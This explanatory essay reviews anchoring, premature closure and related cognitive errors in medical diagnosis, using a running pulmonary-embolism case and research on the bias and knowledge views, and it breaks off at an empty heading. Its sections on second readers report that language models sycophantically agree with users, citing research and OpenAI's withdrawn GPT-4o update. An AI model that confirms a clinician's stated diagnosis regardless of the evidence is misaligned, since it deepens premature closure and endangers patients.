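# Anchoring and premature closure in medical diagnosis, and what they imply for language models that agree too easily

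## How diagnoses are made and how they go wrong

In diagnosis, a physician works out which disease, if any, explains a patient's complaint. A diagnostic error is a diagnosis that is wrong, missed or unintentionally delayed. Research on how physicians reason goes back to the 1970s, and much of the work on their errors describes a pattern in which the physician settles on an answer early and interprets later information in light of it. This pattern now also matters because physicians have begun to put cases to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and these models tend to agree with the person asking.

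Physicians think of a few candidate diagnoses almost at once, then use questions, examination and tests to tell them apart. Pelaccia and colleagues found that emergency physicians formed a quarter of their hypotheses before meeting the patient and three quarters within the first five minutes. Gruppen and colleagues found that primary care physicians identified the correct diagnosis from the chief complaint alone in 78% of cases. An early guess is therefore not a sign of carelessness, because without one a physician would have little basis for choosing the next question.

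The usual explanation of this skill is the dual-process account, a theory from psychology that thinking combines fast, intuitive processing (Type 1) with slow, analytic processing (Type 2). Type 1 works by association. The patient resembles earlier patients, and their diagnosis comes to mind without effort. Type 2 relies on working memory, which can hold only a little at a time. Doctors use it for deliberate steps such as listing the features of a disease, checking them against the case and estimating how likely the disease is.

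Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, point out that later work found both Type 1 and Type 2 thinking prone to error. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who made the theory famous, had held roughly that Type 1 makes the mistakes and Type 2 corrects them, so the theory explains less about diagnostic mistakes than it first seemed to. Fast thinking is also useful. Amoretti and Lalumera (2026), in *Clarifying the muddle*, give the example of a patient with pain in the lower right abdomen, nausea and vomiting. A physician who matches these symptoms to a typical appendicitis will usually be right, and the patient will get treatment sooner.

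### Four errors in one case

Suppose a 72-year-old man comes to an emergency department short of breath. He has had heart failure for six years, meaning his heart pumps weakly and fluid sometimes backs up into his lungs. The triage nurse writes "short of breath, history of heart failure". But his breathlessness today comes from a pulmonary embolism, a clot that has travelled into the arteries of the lung, usually from a vein in the leg. The two conditions can feel much the same to the patient, but heart failure calls for drugs that drain fluid, while a clot calls for drugs that stop it growing. Ly and colleagues (2023) studied real cases like this one using triage notes from US veterans' hospitals.

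**Anchoring** means giving too much weight to an early piece of information and adjusting too little to what comes later. The physician reads the nurse's line and thinks of heart failure. Then she hears that the patient's pain is sharp when he breathes in, sees no fluid on the chest film and notices that his left calf is thicker than his right. Each finding lowers her confidence in heart failure far less than it should.

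**Premature closure** means ceasing to consider reasonable alternatives after reaching a first diagnosis. Amoretti and Lalumera cite the motto "when the diagnosis is made, the thinking stops". In this case, the physician writes "worsening heart failure", orders a diuretic and goes to the next bed. She never looks at the patient's legs, so his calf plays no part in her reasoning.

A physician with **confirmation bias**, by contrast, may keep investigating, but she seeks or credits evidence for a favoured diagnosis more than evidence against it. She orders the blood test for heart failure but not the one for clots. The result is high, as it might be on any day in a man with his history, but she counts it as proof and attributes his swollen calf to fluid.

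**Diagnostic momentum** occurs when a tentative diagnosis becomes an accepted one as it passes from person to person. "Heart failure?" in the emergency note becomes "heart failure" at the handover, and by the next morning the ward team is adjusting the diuretic dose. The team may have reasoned well about the findings in front of them, but they took over the diagnosis without knowing it was tentative.

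The anchored physician gives later evidence too little weight, the one who has closed the case does not look for it, and the one with confirmation bias looks for the part that supports her diagnosis. Momentum needs at least two people. In practice, however, the four overlap. *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors*, a pilot study with simulated patients, found that anchoring was associated with premature closure and with delay in reaching the correct diagnosis. Its proposed explanation is that a physician recovers from an anchor by gathering evidence for and against it, and that premature closure cuts this recovery short while confirmation bias distorts it. The chart of the man in the example would show a diuretic and no scan, which fits all four descriptions.

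Researchers also disagree about what premature closure is. When Graber and colleagues counted the causes in a hundred cases, they found it more often than any other cognitive fault. Amoretti and Lalumera call it a bias, a tendency to accept a result before verifying it. Al Essa and colleagues reject that classification. They think misleading information gives the physician confidence in a wrong hypothesis, and the physician stops early because of that confidence.

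They tested the idea on 58 medical students in the United Arab Emirates, who each diagnosed 12 written cases on a screen. Some cases contained a salient distracting finding, a true but irrelevant detail that points to another disease, such as an old prostate cancer in a man with cirrhosis. On a scale from 0 to 1, accuracy averaged 0.27 without the distraction, 0.17 when it came at the end and 0.11 when it came at the beginning. Students who saw it at the beginning also read faster, at 0.436 seconds per word against 0.490, whereas being torn between two diagnoses would probably have slowed them down.

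This evidence is more direct than that from most earlier studies, which inferred premature closure from signs such as an incomplete list of the patient's problems. It is still not conclusive. The students were told to work as quickly as possible and that first impressions are often right, which encourages premature closure. The time saved on the laboratory results, which they read last, was not statistically significant. Al Essa and colleagues also acknowledge that faster reading would fit confirmation bias, if students skimmed the rest of the case for evidence supporting their initial diagnosis.

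### How common and how harmful

The frequency of diagnostic error depends a good deal on how it is defined. *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* (Khan, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) sets out five widely used definitions. One counts any diagnosis that better information shows was wrong, missed or late. Another counts only cases where the physician could have made the correct diagnosis with the evidence available at the time, so a missed clot that gave no warning sign would not count. The US National Academies' definition also includes correct diagnoses that nobody explained to the patient.

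Hospital studies commonly look for diagnostic errors through chart review, in which physicians reread the records and judge them. Marx, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, which covered 347 patients on the general medical wards of five Swiss hospitals. They found errors in 52 patients (15%), of whom 43 suffered some harm, including five who suffered major harm. In 40 of the 52 cases, the treating physicians had considered the correct diagnosis late or not at all.

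One of their cases is similar to the running example. Three days after her physicians paused her blood thinner, the patient had sharp chest pain when she breathed in, and her oxygen level fell. They suspected pneumonia and kept her under observation. A scan showed clots in both lungs only after she had fainted.

Judgements of this kind are unreliable. The two Swiss reviewers, working separately, agreed on an error in only 18 patients, and they settled the disputed cases through discussion with senior colleagues. Dalal and colleagues used a similar method at an academic hospital in Boston. They reviewed 675 of 9,147 cases, deliberately over-representing high-risk ones, and then weighted the results to represent all the inpatients. The rate of harmful errors was 7.2%, compared with about 12% in the Swiss study.

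Newman-Toker (2025), in *Just how many diagnostic errors and harms are out there, really?*, thinks that chart review misses many diagnostic errors because physicians don't write about diseases they never considered. He cites work at two academic hospitals in which researchers found harmful diagnostic events in the emergency department 18 times as often when they followed patients prospectively, with telephone calls, as when they searched the charts afterwards.

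National totals require more steps of inference. A report for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality suggested that American emergency departments may misdiagnose more than 7.4 million patients a year. The figure drew much attention, but *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home* (2025) traces the report's overall estimates to four small studies, all from outside the United States.

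In *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA*, Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues (2023) made the most careful attempt to estimate the total harm across all care settings. For clots in the veins and lungs, they multiplied about 320,000 new cases a year by 20.4%, the share that published studies found were diagnosed late or missed, to get about 65,000 errors. They multiplied the same 320,000 cases by a serious-harm rate of 10.9% to get about 35,000 people dead or permanently disabled. They did this for 15 vascular diseases, infections and cancers, used average rates for the other diseases in those categories, and scaled up to all diseases. The result was 795,000 deaths and permanent disabilities a year, with a plausible range from 598,000 to 1,023,000.

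The case counts in that calculation are firmer than the harm rates, which rest on five studies with 1,216 errors between them, adjusted with severity weights from malpractice claims. A stricter way of counting hospital cases lowers the total to 549,000. The right diagnosis would not have saved everyone counted in the total, a point that Newman-Toker and colleagues leave open. They estimate that physicians miss a dangerous disease about 11% of the time, and that the chance of serious harm from any one visit to a doctor is below 0.1%. The miss rate varies greatly by disease. Physicians miss only 1.5% of heart attacks, for which hospitals have good blood tests, fixed protocols and financial incentives to follow them.

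None of these totals shows how many errors began with an early idea that nobody gave up. Marx and colleagues came closest, finding that clinicians gave too much weight to a competing or coexisting diagnosis in 26 of their 52 patients. Their reviewers read each chart in chronological order to limit hindsight, but it is hard to exclude.

### How much a finding should change a belief

To say that a physician adjusted too little, one needs a standard for how much she ought to have adjusted. Bayes' rule provides it. In its odds form the rule is a single multiplication:

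posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of a clot are the probability that there is one divided by the probability that there is not. Prior odds are the odds before the new finding, and posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a piece of evidence if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

Take the man with heart failure, with numbers made up for the purpose. On reading the triage note the physician puts the probability of a clot at 10%, so the prior odds are 1 to 9. The chest film then shows no fluid. Suppose that this happens in 60% of such patients who have a clot and in 15% of those who do not. The likelihood ratio is 60/15, or 4, and the odds rise to 4 to 9, a probability of 31%. Now she sees the swollen calf. If its likelihood ratio is 3, the odds become 12 to 9, and a clot is more likely than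 not, at 57%. (Multiplying one ratio after another like this is valid only if, with or without a clot, the one finding does not make the other more likely.)

The product is the same in any order, so it should not matter which finding comes first. Order does affect an anchored physician, because whatever came first has already fixed her view. In the formula, she uses likelihood ratios too close to 1. If she assigns 1.5 to the clear film and 1.2 to the calf finding, she ends at 17% and sees no urgent reason for a scan. A physician who has closed the case stops multiplying and stays at 10%. The mistake in momentum is less obvious. A ward physician may count the same line of the triage note twice, once when she reads it and again when she takes the emergency department's diagnosis, which came from that note, as fresh evidence of heart failure.

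### A second reader that agrees

A colleague's opinion is also evidence, with a likelihood ratio like any other finding. This is the reason to use a second reader, a person or system that judges a case after or alongside the first clinician. But if the colleague would have said "heart failure" whatever was wrong with the patient, the ratio is 1 and her agreement doesn't change the odds of heart failure.

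Language models are now candidates for this role, but they have a well-documented tendency, called sycophancy, to agree with a user's stated view whether or not it is correct. This is partly because of how developers train them. People compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer, a second model learns to predict those choices, and the developers then adjust the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. If people like agreement even slightly more than they should, answers that agree with the user will score higher.

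In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that answers matching the user's views were more likely to be preferred in the comparison data, and that both people and preference models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. The models they tested are long out of date, but the problem has persisted in later models. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, because the update had made the model too agreeable. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that its changes had weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. This is a developer's account of its own mistake, not a controlled experiment, but it is consistent with what Sharma and colleagues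 found.

Suppose the physician types in the man's symptoms, adds that she suspects heart failure, and the model agrees. A more useful response might have raised an alternative she had stopped considering, included information about clots that she did not know, or given a judgement not influenced by the triage note. Which of these she needed depends on why she went wrong.

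## The view that physicians stop thinking too early

Many physicians who write about diagnostic error think it comes mostly from flawed thinking and rarely from ignorance. The physician in the example knows that a clot in the lung makes people breathless and that a swollen calf is a warning sign, but she missed this clot because she had stopped considering other diagnoses.

Pat Croskerry, a Canadian emergency physician, has done much to develop this view, and Mark Graber and colleagues supplied its best-known numbers. Redelmeier (2005), in *Improving patient care. The cognitive psychology of missed diagnoses*, applied it to a single case, tracing the failure to diagnose a bone infection to several mental shortcuts.

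One argument for the view is that the rate of misdiagnosis in autopsy studies did not change significantly over a century in which medical knowledge and technology improved enormously (Croskerry, 2009, *A Universal Model of Diagnostic Reasoning*). If ignorance caused most errors, the rate should have fallen. But hospitals perform far fewer autopsies than they used to, and if they now choose the more puzzling deaths, the early and late figures are not comparable.

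### Anchoring in the laboratory

The psychology behind the view comes from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who studied how people make estimates when they are unsure. In one experiment described in their paper *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number between 0 and 100. They then said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and moved up or down from it to reach their estimate. The median estimate was 25% among people who started from 10 and 45% among those who started from 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

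In another experiment, high school students had five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. The first group's median estimate was 2,250 and the second's was 512, while the correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people multiply the first few numbers and then extrapolate, but not far enough. This experiment is closer to what happens in a clinic because the students made their own anchors from an unfinished calculation, much as a physician forms an impression from the first lines of a case.

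Adjusting too little can also make people overconfident. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group about 24 quantities, such as the distance from New Delhi to Peking. For each quantity, people named either a value they thought the true figure had only a 10% chance of exceeding, or one they thought it had only a 10% chance of falling below. The true figure lay beyond their values 24% of the time, apparently because they started from their best guess and didn't move far enough away from it. A second group saw typical answers from the first and judged the odds directly. Their median odds were 3 to 1, where the first group's answers implied 9 to 1, and they were slightly too cautious. People's confidence therefore depended partly on where the question made them start. By the same reasoning, a physician who starts from heart failure will probably underestimate the chance that she is wrong.

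Physicians might do the same with patients, since expertise doesn't reliably prevent such mistakes. Tversky and Kahneman found that people trained in statistics avoided elementary mistakes but made similar ones in harder problems when they relied on intuition. Emergency physicians also have to make many decisions with little time. *Achieving Quality in Clinical Decision Making* (Croskerry, 2002) describes mental shortcuts as a sensible adaptation to those conditions, though one that occasionally fails.

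The laboratory findings may not apply directly to the clinic, because a triage note carries information and the number on the wheel did not. A man with six years of heart failure is more likely than most people to be breathless because of it, so a physician should stay fairly close to that starting point until she learns more. The experiments show that people move too little from a worthless anchor, but not how far they should move from a useful one. Croskerry acknowledged in 2009 that there had been little research on how biases affect real clinical decisions, although psychologists had by then named more than fifty of them.

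### How the override fails

Croskerry models the dual-process account as a sequence of steps, and calls Type 1 and Type 2 processing "System 1" and "System 2". The physician either recognises a pattern in the patient's symptoms and signs or does not. If she does, Type 1 processing gives her an answer at once. Shingles, for example, usually causes a rash on one side of the body, along the strip of skin that a single nerve supplies. The rash means nothing to a student seeing it for the first time, but after the student has reasoned slowly through enough cases, the diagnosis becomes automatic.

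If the physician recognises nothing, or the case is ambiguous, she switches to Type 2 reasoning. A headache across the whole head could come from muscle tension, migraine, meningitis or bleeding around the brain, so she has to work through the possibilities.

The switch depends on her noticing that she doesn't recognise the pattern, so it can fail when one disease looks like another and she recognises the wrong one. Unusual cases cause trouble for a similar reason. Croskerry cites a large study of acute coronary syndrome, a sudden reduction in blood flow to the heart. Diagnostic errors were ten times as common in patients without chest pain, the main symptom.

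The model has a safeguard against this, which Croskerry calls the rational override. Type 2 can monitor the answer Type 1 produces and reject it. If the rash crosses the midline of the body, the physician should doubt that it is shingles and start again. But monitoring takes effort, and it works best when she is rested and undistracted. Croskerry cites research in which fatigue and lack of sleep raised the rate of diagnostic error as much as fivefold. The breathless man's clear chest film should have set off the override, but a tired physician with a full waiting room may let it pass and keep her first answer without checking it.

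Intuition can also override analysis. A physician may learn a scoring rule for estimating the probability of a clot in the lung, agree that it is the best method, and then ignore it because she feels that a particular patient doesn't have a clot. Croskerry allows that she will sometimes be right, since a rule cannot cover everything about a patient. But he thinks ignoring the rule as a general policy is irrational, and he regards the belief that one can always do better than the rule as a major source of diagnostic error.

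The model explains how such errors could happen but doesn't measure how often they do. It also describes errors as relatively common in Type 1 processing and rare in Type 2, but later findings of errors in both have weakened that contrast. Croskerry himself warns that real reasoning doesn't fall neatly into two systems and may move back and forth between them. A slower second look could still catch some mistakes, but it can also lead a physician to abandon a correct diagnosis.

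### Counting the causes in real cases

Supporters of this view most often cite numbers from Graber, Franklin and Gordon's *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (2005). The researchers collected 100 diagnostic errors involving internists, physicians who specialise in adult medicine. The cases came from autopsies that contradicted the diagnosis, hospitals' quality assurance work and voluntary reports. The researchers reviewed the records and, where they could, interviewed the people involved. Ninety of the cases involved injury, including 33 deaths.

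In seven cases they found only "no-fault" causes. In the other 93 they identified 548 factors, or 5.9 per case. They divided these into cognitive factors (the physician's perception, knowledge and reasoning) and system-related factors (such as poor procedures, inefficient processes, and problems with teamwork and communication). Cognitive factors contributed to 74% of the cases and system-related factors to 65%.

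The most common cognitive problems involved synthesis, or putting the findings together. Premature closure was the most common single cause. Graber and colleagues also often found that physicians had misjudged which findings mattered, misperceived something or been misled by a mental shortcut. Faulty or inadequate knowledge was uncommon, which suggests that most of these physicians knew enough to reach the correct diagnosis.

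However, the percentages overlap. Only 93 of the 100 cases had a factor of either kind, so about 46 must have had both, while about 28 had only cognitive factors and 19 had only system-related ones. Most commonly, then, a physician reasoned badly in a hospital that also made the mistake easier. Graber and colleagues concluded that diagnostic errors usually have several causes, typically of both kinds.

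Later accounts tend to omit this detail. A commentary on PSNet, the US government's patient safety website, puts the share of diagnostic errors with a cognitive component at about 75%. A column in I.M. Matters (2011), a magazine for internists, goes further and attributes about 80% of misdiagnoses to cognitive errors. The 100 cases were errors that someone had noticed and thought worth reporting or investigating, and most were harmful. Because they were not a random sample, they cannot show what share of all diagnostic errors involves bad reasoning. The reviewers also knew how each case had ended, which can make an overlooked alternative seem more obvious than it was.

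Premature closure is also a problematic category because it describes what a physician did but not why. She may have stopped looking for other diagnoses because she was overconfident, or because she could not think of any.

For *Diagnostic Error in Medicine*, Schiff, Hasan and colleagues (2009) asked physicians across the United States, by post and at hospital lectures, to describe diagnostic errors they had made or seen. After discarding unclear reports, they had 583 errors from 283 physicians, who had made 30% of the errors themselves and seen colleagues make most of the rest. They classified each error by the step at which the diagnosis had mainly gone wrong. Testing accounted for 44% and the physician's assessment of the case for 32%. The most common single failure, at 19% of all errors, was considering the correct diagnosis too late or not at all. Among the 162 errors with the most serious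 consequences, that share was 24%.

The 32% for assessment does not contradict Graber's 74% for cognitive factors, because the two teams counted differently. Graber and colleagues recorded every factor that contributed to a case, whereas Schiff and colleagues gave each case one main cause. Schiff's team also points out that testing and assessment are hard to separate, because a physician who never thinks of a disease will not order the test for it.

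Clots in the lung were one of the two diagnoses that physicians in Schiff's study most often reported as missed. The other was drug reactions or overdoses. In 46% of the clot cases, the main failure was not considering the diagnosis or considering it late. One patient was suddenly short of breath after two or three days of immobility, with a fast pulse and rapid breathing. The patient had had pneumonia before, and the physicians took this for another bout, although the patient had no fever or rise in white blood cells.

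Physicians at the lectures had 10 to 12 minutes to write these reports from memory, and the researchers had no access to the patients' records. When two of the researchers independently classified the same 60 cases, their agreement on where the diagnosis had gone wrong was only moderate.

Malpractice claims support the emphasis on judgement, but not the idea that lack of knowledge is rarely a factor. *Missed and delayed diagnoses in the ambulatory setting* (Gandhi, Kachalia and colleagues, 2006) examined 181 errors from closed claims and found failures of judgement in 79%, of vigilance or memory in 59% and of knowledge in 48%. However, the reviewers knew how the lawsuits had ended, and disputed cases may differ from ordinary ones.

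### Making the physician look again

If the override fails because nothing triggers it, the obvious remedy is to trigger it deliberately. Croskerry (2003), in *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking*, argues that cognitive errors underlie most diagnostic errors in emergency departments and are highly preventable. His method relies on metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. A physician learns which situations tend to mislead her and prepares a rule for each, called a **cognitive forcing strategy**. For example, she might decide always to examine the legs before blaming breathlessness on an old diagnosis. The rule can work even when she feels no doubt, which matters because an anchored physician feels very little. But she has to notice that she is in the situation the rule was made for.

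A stricter version builds the check into the equipment. Many cash machines return the card before they release the money, so that a customer cannot take the cash and forget the card. Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede (2013) discuss these checks, called forcing functions, among the main methods of debiasing. In a hospital, the ordering system might block an order for a diuretic until the physician entered at least one alternative diagnosis.

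A **diagnostic time-out** is a planned pause in which the physician reviews the case and asks whether the diagnosis explains every finding. It might come before a patient goes home or moves to a ward. *Cognitive biases associated with medical decisions*, a systematic review, reproduces Ely and colleagues' version of Croskerry's model, in which this pause, possibly with a checklist, triggers the override.

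The simplest remedy is for the physician to ask what else it could be. People notice what is present more easily than what is missing, and she cannot count a finding in favour of a diagnosis she has not considered. Once "clot" is on her list, the clear chest film and the swollen calf count in its favour. Before that, they were only details that heart failure explained badly. But she can easily treat the question as a formality, writing "pneumonia, unlikely" and carrying on, and she can name only diseases she knows.

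Except for a forcing function built into the equipment, these remedies usually have to be started by the physician, who already feels sure of her diagnosis. Croskerry and colleagues acknowledge that many of the individual obstacles to debiasing are themselves biases. Norman (2016), in *The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning*, concludes that teaching people to recognise biases does not reduce their errors.

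### What a tool would have to do

An outside prompt could make physicians reconsider a diagnosis even when they have no doubts of their own. Croskerry compares metacognition to the monitoring step that a decision-support tool forces on its user. But older programs such as DXplain, which suggests diseases that fit a list of findings, helped only physicians who chose to consult them. A physician who is already certain that a patient has heart failure has little reason to do so.

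On this view, a useful tool would prompt the physician to reconsider a diagnosis as soon as she settles on it. Hospital software could detect this when she enters a diagnosis or orders a treatment. The tool could then point out that the clear chest film fits heart failure poorly, mention a clot as a dangerous alternative and suggest a scan to tell them apart. An hour earlier, the prompt might come too soon, before she had settled on anything. By the next morning it would be late, because the ward team would already be adjusting the diuretic.

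The tool would have to warn physicians only when an important finding did not fit the diagnosis or when missing the alternative would be especially dangerous. Most first impressions are right, and physicians would soon learn to click past a warning that appeared every time.

A language model that simply agrees would do harm at this point, because a physician who types in "heart failure" and gets a confident confirmation has one more reason to stop considering other diagnoses. The model could avoid this without knowing more medicine than she does. She already knows what a swollen calf can mean, so the model would only need to give her a reason to look at the man's legs.

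## The view that physicians lack the knowledge to tell diseases apart

A group of psychologists and physicians, most of them at McMaster University in Canada and Erasmus University in Rotterdam, think physicians make diagnostic errors because they do not know, or cannot recall, the findings that distinguish diseases that look alike. The physician in the example could probably answer an exam question about swollen calves. But heart failure also makes legs swell, usually both, while a clot typically affects one. She may not know how much that difference matters, or may not think of it when she is looking at a breathless man with a bad heart.

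Eva and Norman's *Heuristics and biases* (2005) was an early critique of the emphasis on bias. It argued that mental shortcuts usually work well and that lapses in reasoning come from specific gaps in knowledge. *Dual process models of clinical reasoning* (Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues, 2024) argues more categorically that errors come from a lack of access to the right knowledge rather than from faulty processing. *Diagnostic reasoning and cognitive error in emergency medicine* (Pelaccia, Sherbino and colleagues, 2024) compares fast and slow thinking to engines and knowledge to their fuel, and attributes errors to problems with knowledge.

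In terms of Bayes' rule, the anchored physician used likelihood ratios too close to 1. She may have known the right values but been kept from using them by her first impression, or she may have believed that the clear film and the swollen calf were only weak evidence. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because her notes would look the same in either case.

### Stored patients and illness scripts

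In the 1970s Arthur Elstein and colleagues watched physicians and students examine simulated patients and think aloud. They hoped to find the method that experts use, so that medical schools could teach it. But the students used the same method as the experts, making an early guess and then testing it, and differed only in that their guesses were worse. Success on one case also did not predict success on the next, even when both cases came from the same specialty.

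Elstein called this second finding content specificity. It is hard to reconcile with the view that good diagnosis depends on a general skill, because a careful reasoner should be careful with every patient. Monteiro, Sherbino and colleagues (2020) even call general thinking skills a myth. The finding does not rule out bias, though, since a misleading triage note in one case and not in another would also make a physician's results uneven.

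Researchers then turned to what experts know and how they store it. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* (Schmidt and Mamede, 2020) describes one influential idea, the **illness script**, as a mental scenario of a disease. It includes the conditions in which the disease arises, what goes wrong in the body, and the resulting symptoms and signs. A good script for a clot in the lung might begin with several days in bed or a pause in blood thinners, followed by sudden breathlessness, pain on breathing in, one swollen leg and a chest X-ray showing no fluid.

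Before they form scripts, students learn chains of causes and use them to explain symptoms one at a time, which is slow. With practice, they compress a chain into a label. Given a patient with a heart valve infection that had spread through the blood, students reasoned step by step from a contaminated syringe to the symptoms, while experts thought "sepsis". As physicians see more patients, they add details about who gets the disease and how it looks. They also remember individual patients, and a new patient can remind them of an earlier one.

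According to *Using script theory to cultivate illness script formation and clinical reasoning*, people interpret a scene by comparing what a script predicts with what they see until one script fits well enough to act on. If so, the same process explains premature closure. A physician with a detailed script for heart failure and a thin one for clots will find that heart failure fits and stop there.

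### Why fast and slow thinking both fail

The associations behind fast thinking grow stronger as a physician sees more similar patients and as those patients share more features, so they are often an excellent guide. Radiologists can detect abnormalities in an image with about 70% accuracy after seeing it for a fifth of a second. But recent and vivid cases also come to mind more easily, whether or not they are relevant. In one set of experiments, a skin case was easier to diagnose after a similar one. In another study, physicians' diagnoses shifted because a patient had the same occupation as an earlier patient.

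Slow thinking is limited by working memory. The physician may be trying to keep in mind the chest film, the calf, a blood test and the probabilities of three diseases, and she can easily forget one or combine them wrongly. Slow thinking also draws on the same knowledge as intuition, so she won't come up with something she never learned by thinking for another ten minutes.

Norman and his colleagues place premature closure and confirmation bias mainly in this slower stage, because both occur while a physician gathers findings and puts them together. In an earlier paper, Norman concluded that fast thinking is no more prone to bias or error than slow thinking.

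Whether analysis helps seems to depend on what the person already knows. Mamede and Schmidt developed a technique called deliberate reflection, in which physicians list the findings in a case, mark those that do not fit their diagnosis, and test alternatives in the same way. In one experiment, this kind of analysis helped residents (qualified doctors in specialist training) only with complex cases, and medical students only with simple ones. Presumably the residents could solve the simple cases anyway, and the students did not know enough to solve the complex ones however long they reflected.

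### What each view predicts

In the review that found no benefit from teaching physicians about biases, Norman, Mamede, Schmidt and three colleagues derived opposite predictions from the two views.

| | If biases cause the errors | If gaps in knowledge cause the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | Errors do not fall as knowledge and experience grow | Errors fall as knowledge and experience grow |
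| Speed | Hurry and distraction cause more errors, because they disrupt analysis | Hurry and distraction matter little, so far as expertise rests on fast recognition |
| Remedy | Physicians correct errors by recognising the bias and switching to analysis | Physicians correct errors by applying specific knowledge |

The first row is unfair to Croskerry's view. His model includes a student who learns through practice to recognise shingles at a glance, so he too would expect experience to prevent some errors. Evidence that experience prevents errors therefore supports the knowledge view but does little to weaken his. The third row separates the views better, because a physician can learn about biases without learning more medicine, and vice versa.

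The evidence on experience mostly favours the knowledge view. Sherbino and colleagues found that physicians' accuracy on written cases correlated moderately with their national licensing examination scores and with the number of similar cases they reported having seen. Weber and colleagues found that physicians who had seen similar cases were quicker and more likely to think of the right diagnosis. In a study by Groves and colleagues, family physicians were worse than residents at gathering and interpreting data but more accurate overall, apparently because they started with better hypotheses. *Toward Safer Diagnoses*, a narrative review, cites work on real patients that links greater diagnostic knowledge to fewer bad outcomes when the risk of error was high.

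Senior residents usually make fewer errors than junior ones, but most studies find that accuracy declines slightly as physicians get older. One reason may be that physicians learn from experience only if they find out what was wrong with the patient. Pelaccia and colleagues note that emergency physicians often don't find out until long afterwards, if at all. Unless somebody tells the physician that the man she diagnosed with heart failure had a clot, she will go on believing that her diagnosis was right.

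### Teaching residents what separates look-alike diseases

Correlations cannot show that knowledge prevents errors, since well-informed physicians may also be more careful. In *'Immunising' physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020) therefore taught physicians about certain diseases and later tried to mislead them through availability bias, the tendency to favour a diagnosis because it comes easily to mind. The participants were 91 second-year internal medicine residents at eight teaching hospitals in Brazil.

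The first session lasted two hours. The researchers randomly assigned each resident to practise on written cases of either jaundice or chronic diarrhoea. The residents diagnosed each case and then filled in a table comparing their diagnosis with alternatives. For every disease, they listed the findings that supported it, those that counted against it, and those they would have expected but did not see. They circled findings that belonged to only one disease and listed the **discriminating features**, meaning findings that help decide between the alternatives. They then compared their tables with ones completed by four specialists and marked the features they had missed.

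The residents returned a week later for what they believed were two unrelated studies. In the first, they read several cases with a diagnosis attached and judged how likely each diagnosis was to be correct. One case was included to bring a particular disease to mind. Some residents read a case of viral hepatitis, which causes jaundice, and others read a case of inflammatory bowel disease, which causes diarrhoea. In the second study, everyone diagnosed the same six new cases. Three looked like hepatitis and three like inflammatory bowel disease, but all six had other causes.

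On the cases that resembled the planted one, residents who had practised on that group of diseases averaged 0.40 out of 1, and those who had practised on the other group averaged 0.24 (difference 0.16, 95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.27). Residents with the relevant practice also gave the planted diagnosis half as often, an average of 0.30 times across three cases compared with 0.60.

On the three cases that did not resemble the planted one, the same two groups scored 0.36 and 0.41, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Every resident had practised on one of two sets of diseases, and on these cases the group that scored 0.41 had the relevant practice. The practice therefore made little difference to accuracy when nothing was misleading the residents. Residents without the relevant practice scored 0.24 on cases that resembled the planted one, compared with 0.36 on cases that did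 not, while residents with it scored about the same on both.

This is good evidence that knowledge of particular diseases can protect physicians against a bias, even when nobody warns them about it. It also shows that the bias was real, because a single earlier case misled residents who lacked that knowledge. Mamede and colleagues accept that bias can influence reasoning, but they think physicians are susceptible to it mainly because they don't know enough.

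Even the protected residents got most of the cases wrong, though the cases were hard. The written cases contained all the information the residents needed, whereas a physician has to go and look at the man's legs. Practice on jaundice cases did not help with diarrhoea cases, so a training programme would have to cover one group of diseases after another, probably with repeats. The experiment had no group that learned about biases instead, so it did not compare the two remedies directly. It also tested the influence of a diagnosis remembered from an earlier patient, which is not quite the same as an anchor in the patient's own notes.

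*Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias* (Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues, 2020) reports a companion experiment that measured what physicians already knew. Sixty-two residents in Rotterdam saw planted cases, diagnosed eight new ones, and then had up to two seconds to decide whether each of a series of findings belonged to a given disease. The half who recognised more discriminating features gave a planted diagnosis an average of 0.35 times in the four vulnerable cases, against 0.97 for the other half. Both halves had been in practice for about the same time and spent just over 79 seconds on each of these cases, so the better-informed residents did not seem to do better by thinking harder.

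This second result is weaker because the researchers did not determine how much each resident knew, so the two halves may have differed in other ways. The less-informed residents made more of these errors after seeing a similar planted case than without one, but the increase was not quite statistically significant.

### Why case reviews cannot settle the cause

Anyone who holds the knowledge view has to explain why Graber and colleagues attributed only about 3% of the 100 errors they studied to missing knowledge. Mamede and colleagues reply that reviewers can often see what went wrong in a physician's reasoning but not why. In one of the 100 cases, a physician diagnosed sepsis in a patient who had a bone marrow disease and a high but stable white cell count. The reviewers recorded that the physician had made too much of the count, which sounds like a bias. But the physician may not have known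 that the marrow disease could produce such a count, and so would have had no reason to doubt the diagnosis.

Conversely, a physician who seems ignorant may have known the fact and failed to use it. Norman and his co-authors concede that they framed their review as a choice between two causes when both probably contribute. They also say existing studies cannot show how the two interact, let alone how many errors each causes. The later claim by Norman and colleagues that errors do not come from faulty processing is stronger than this evidence supports.

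### Naming the disease and the finding

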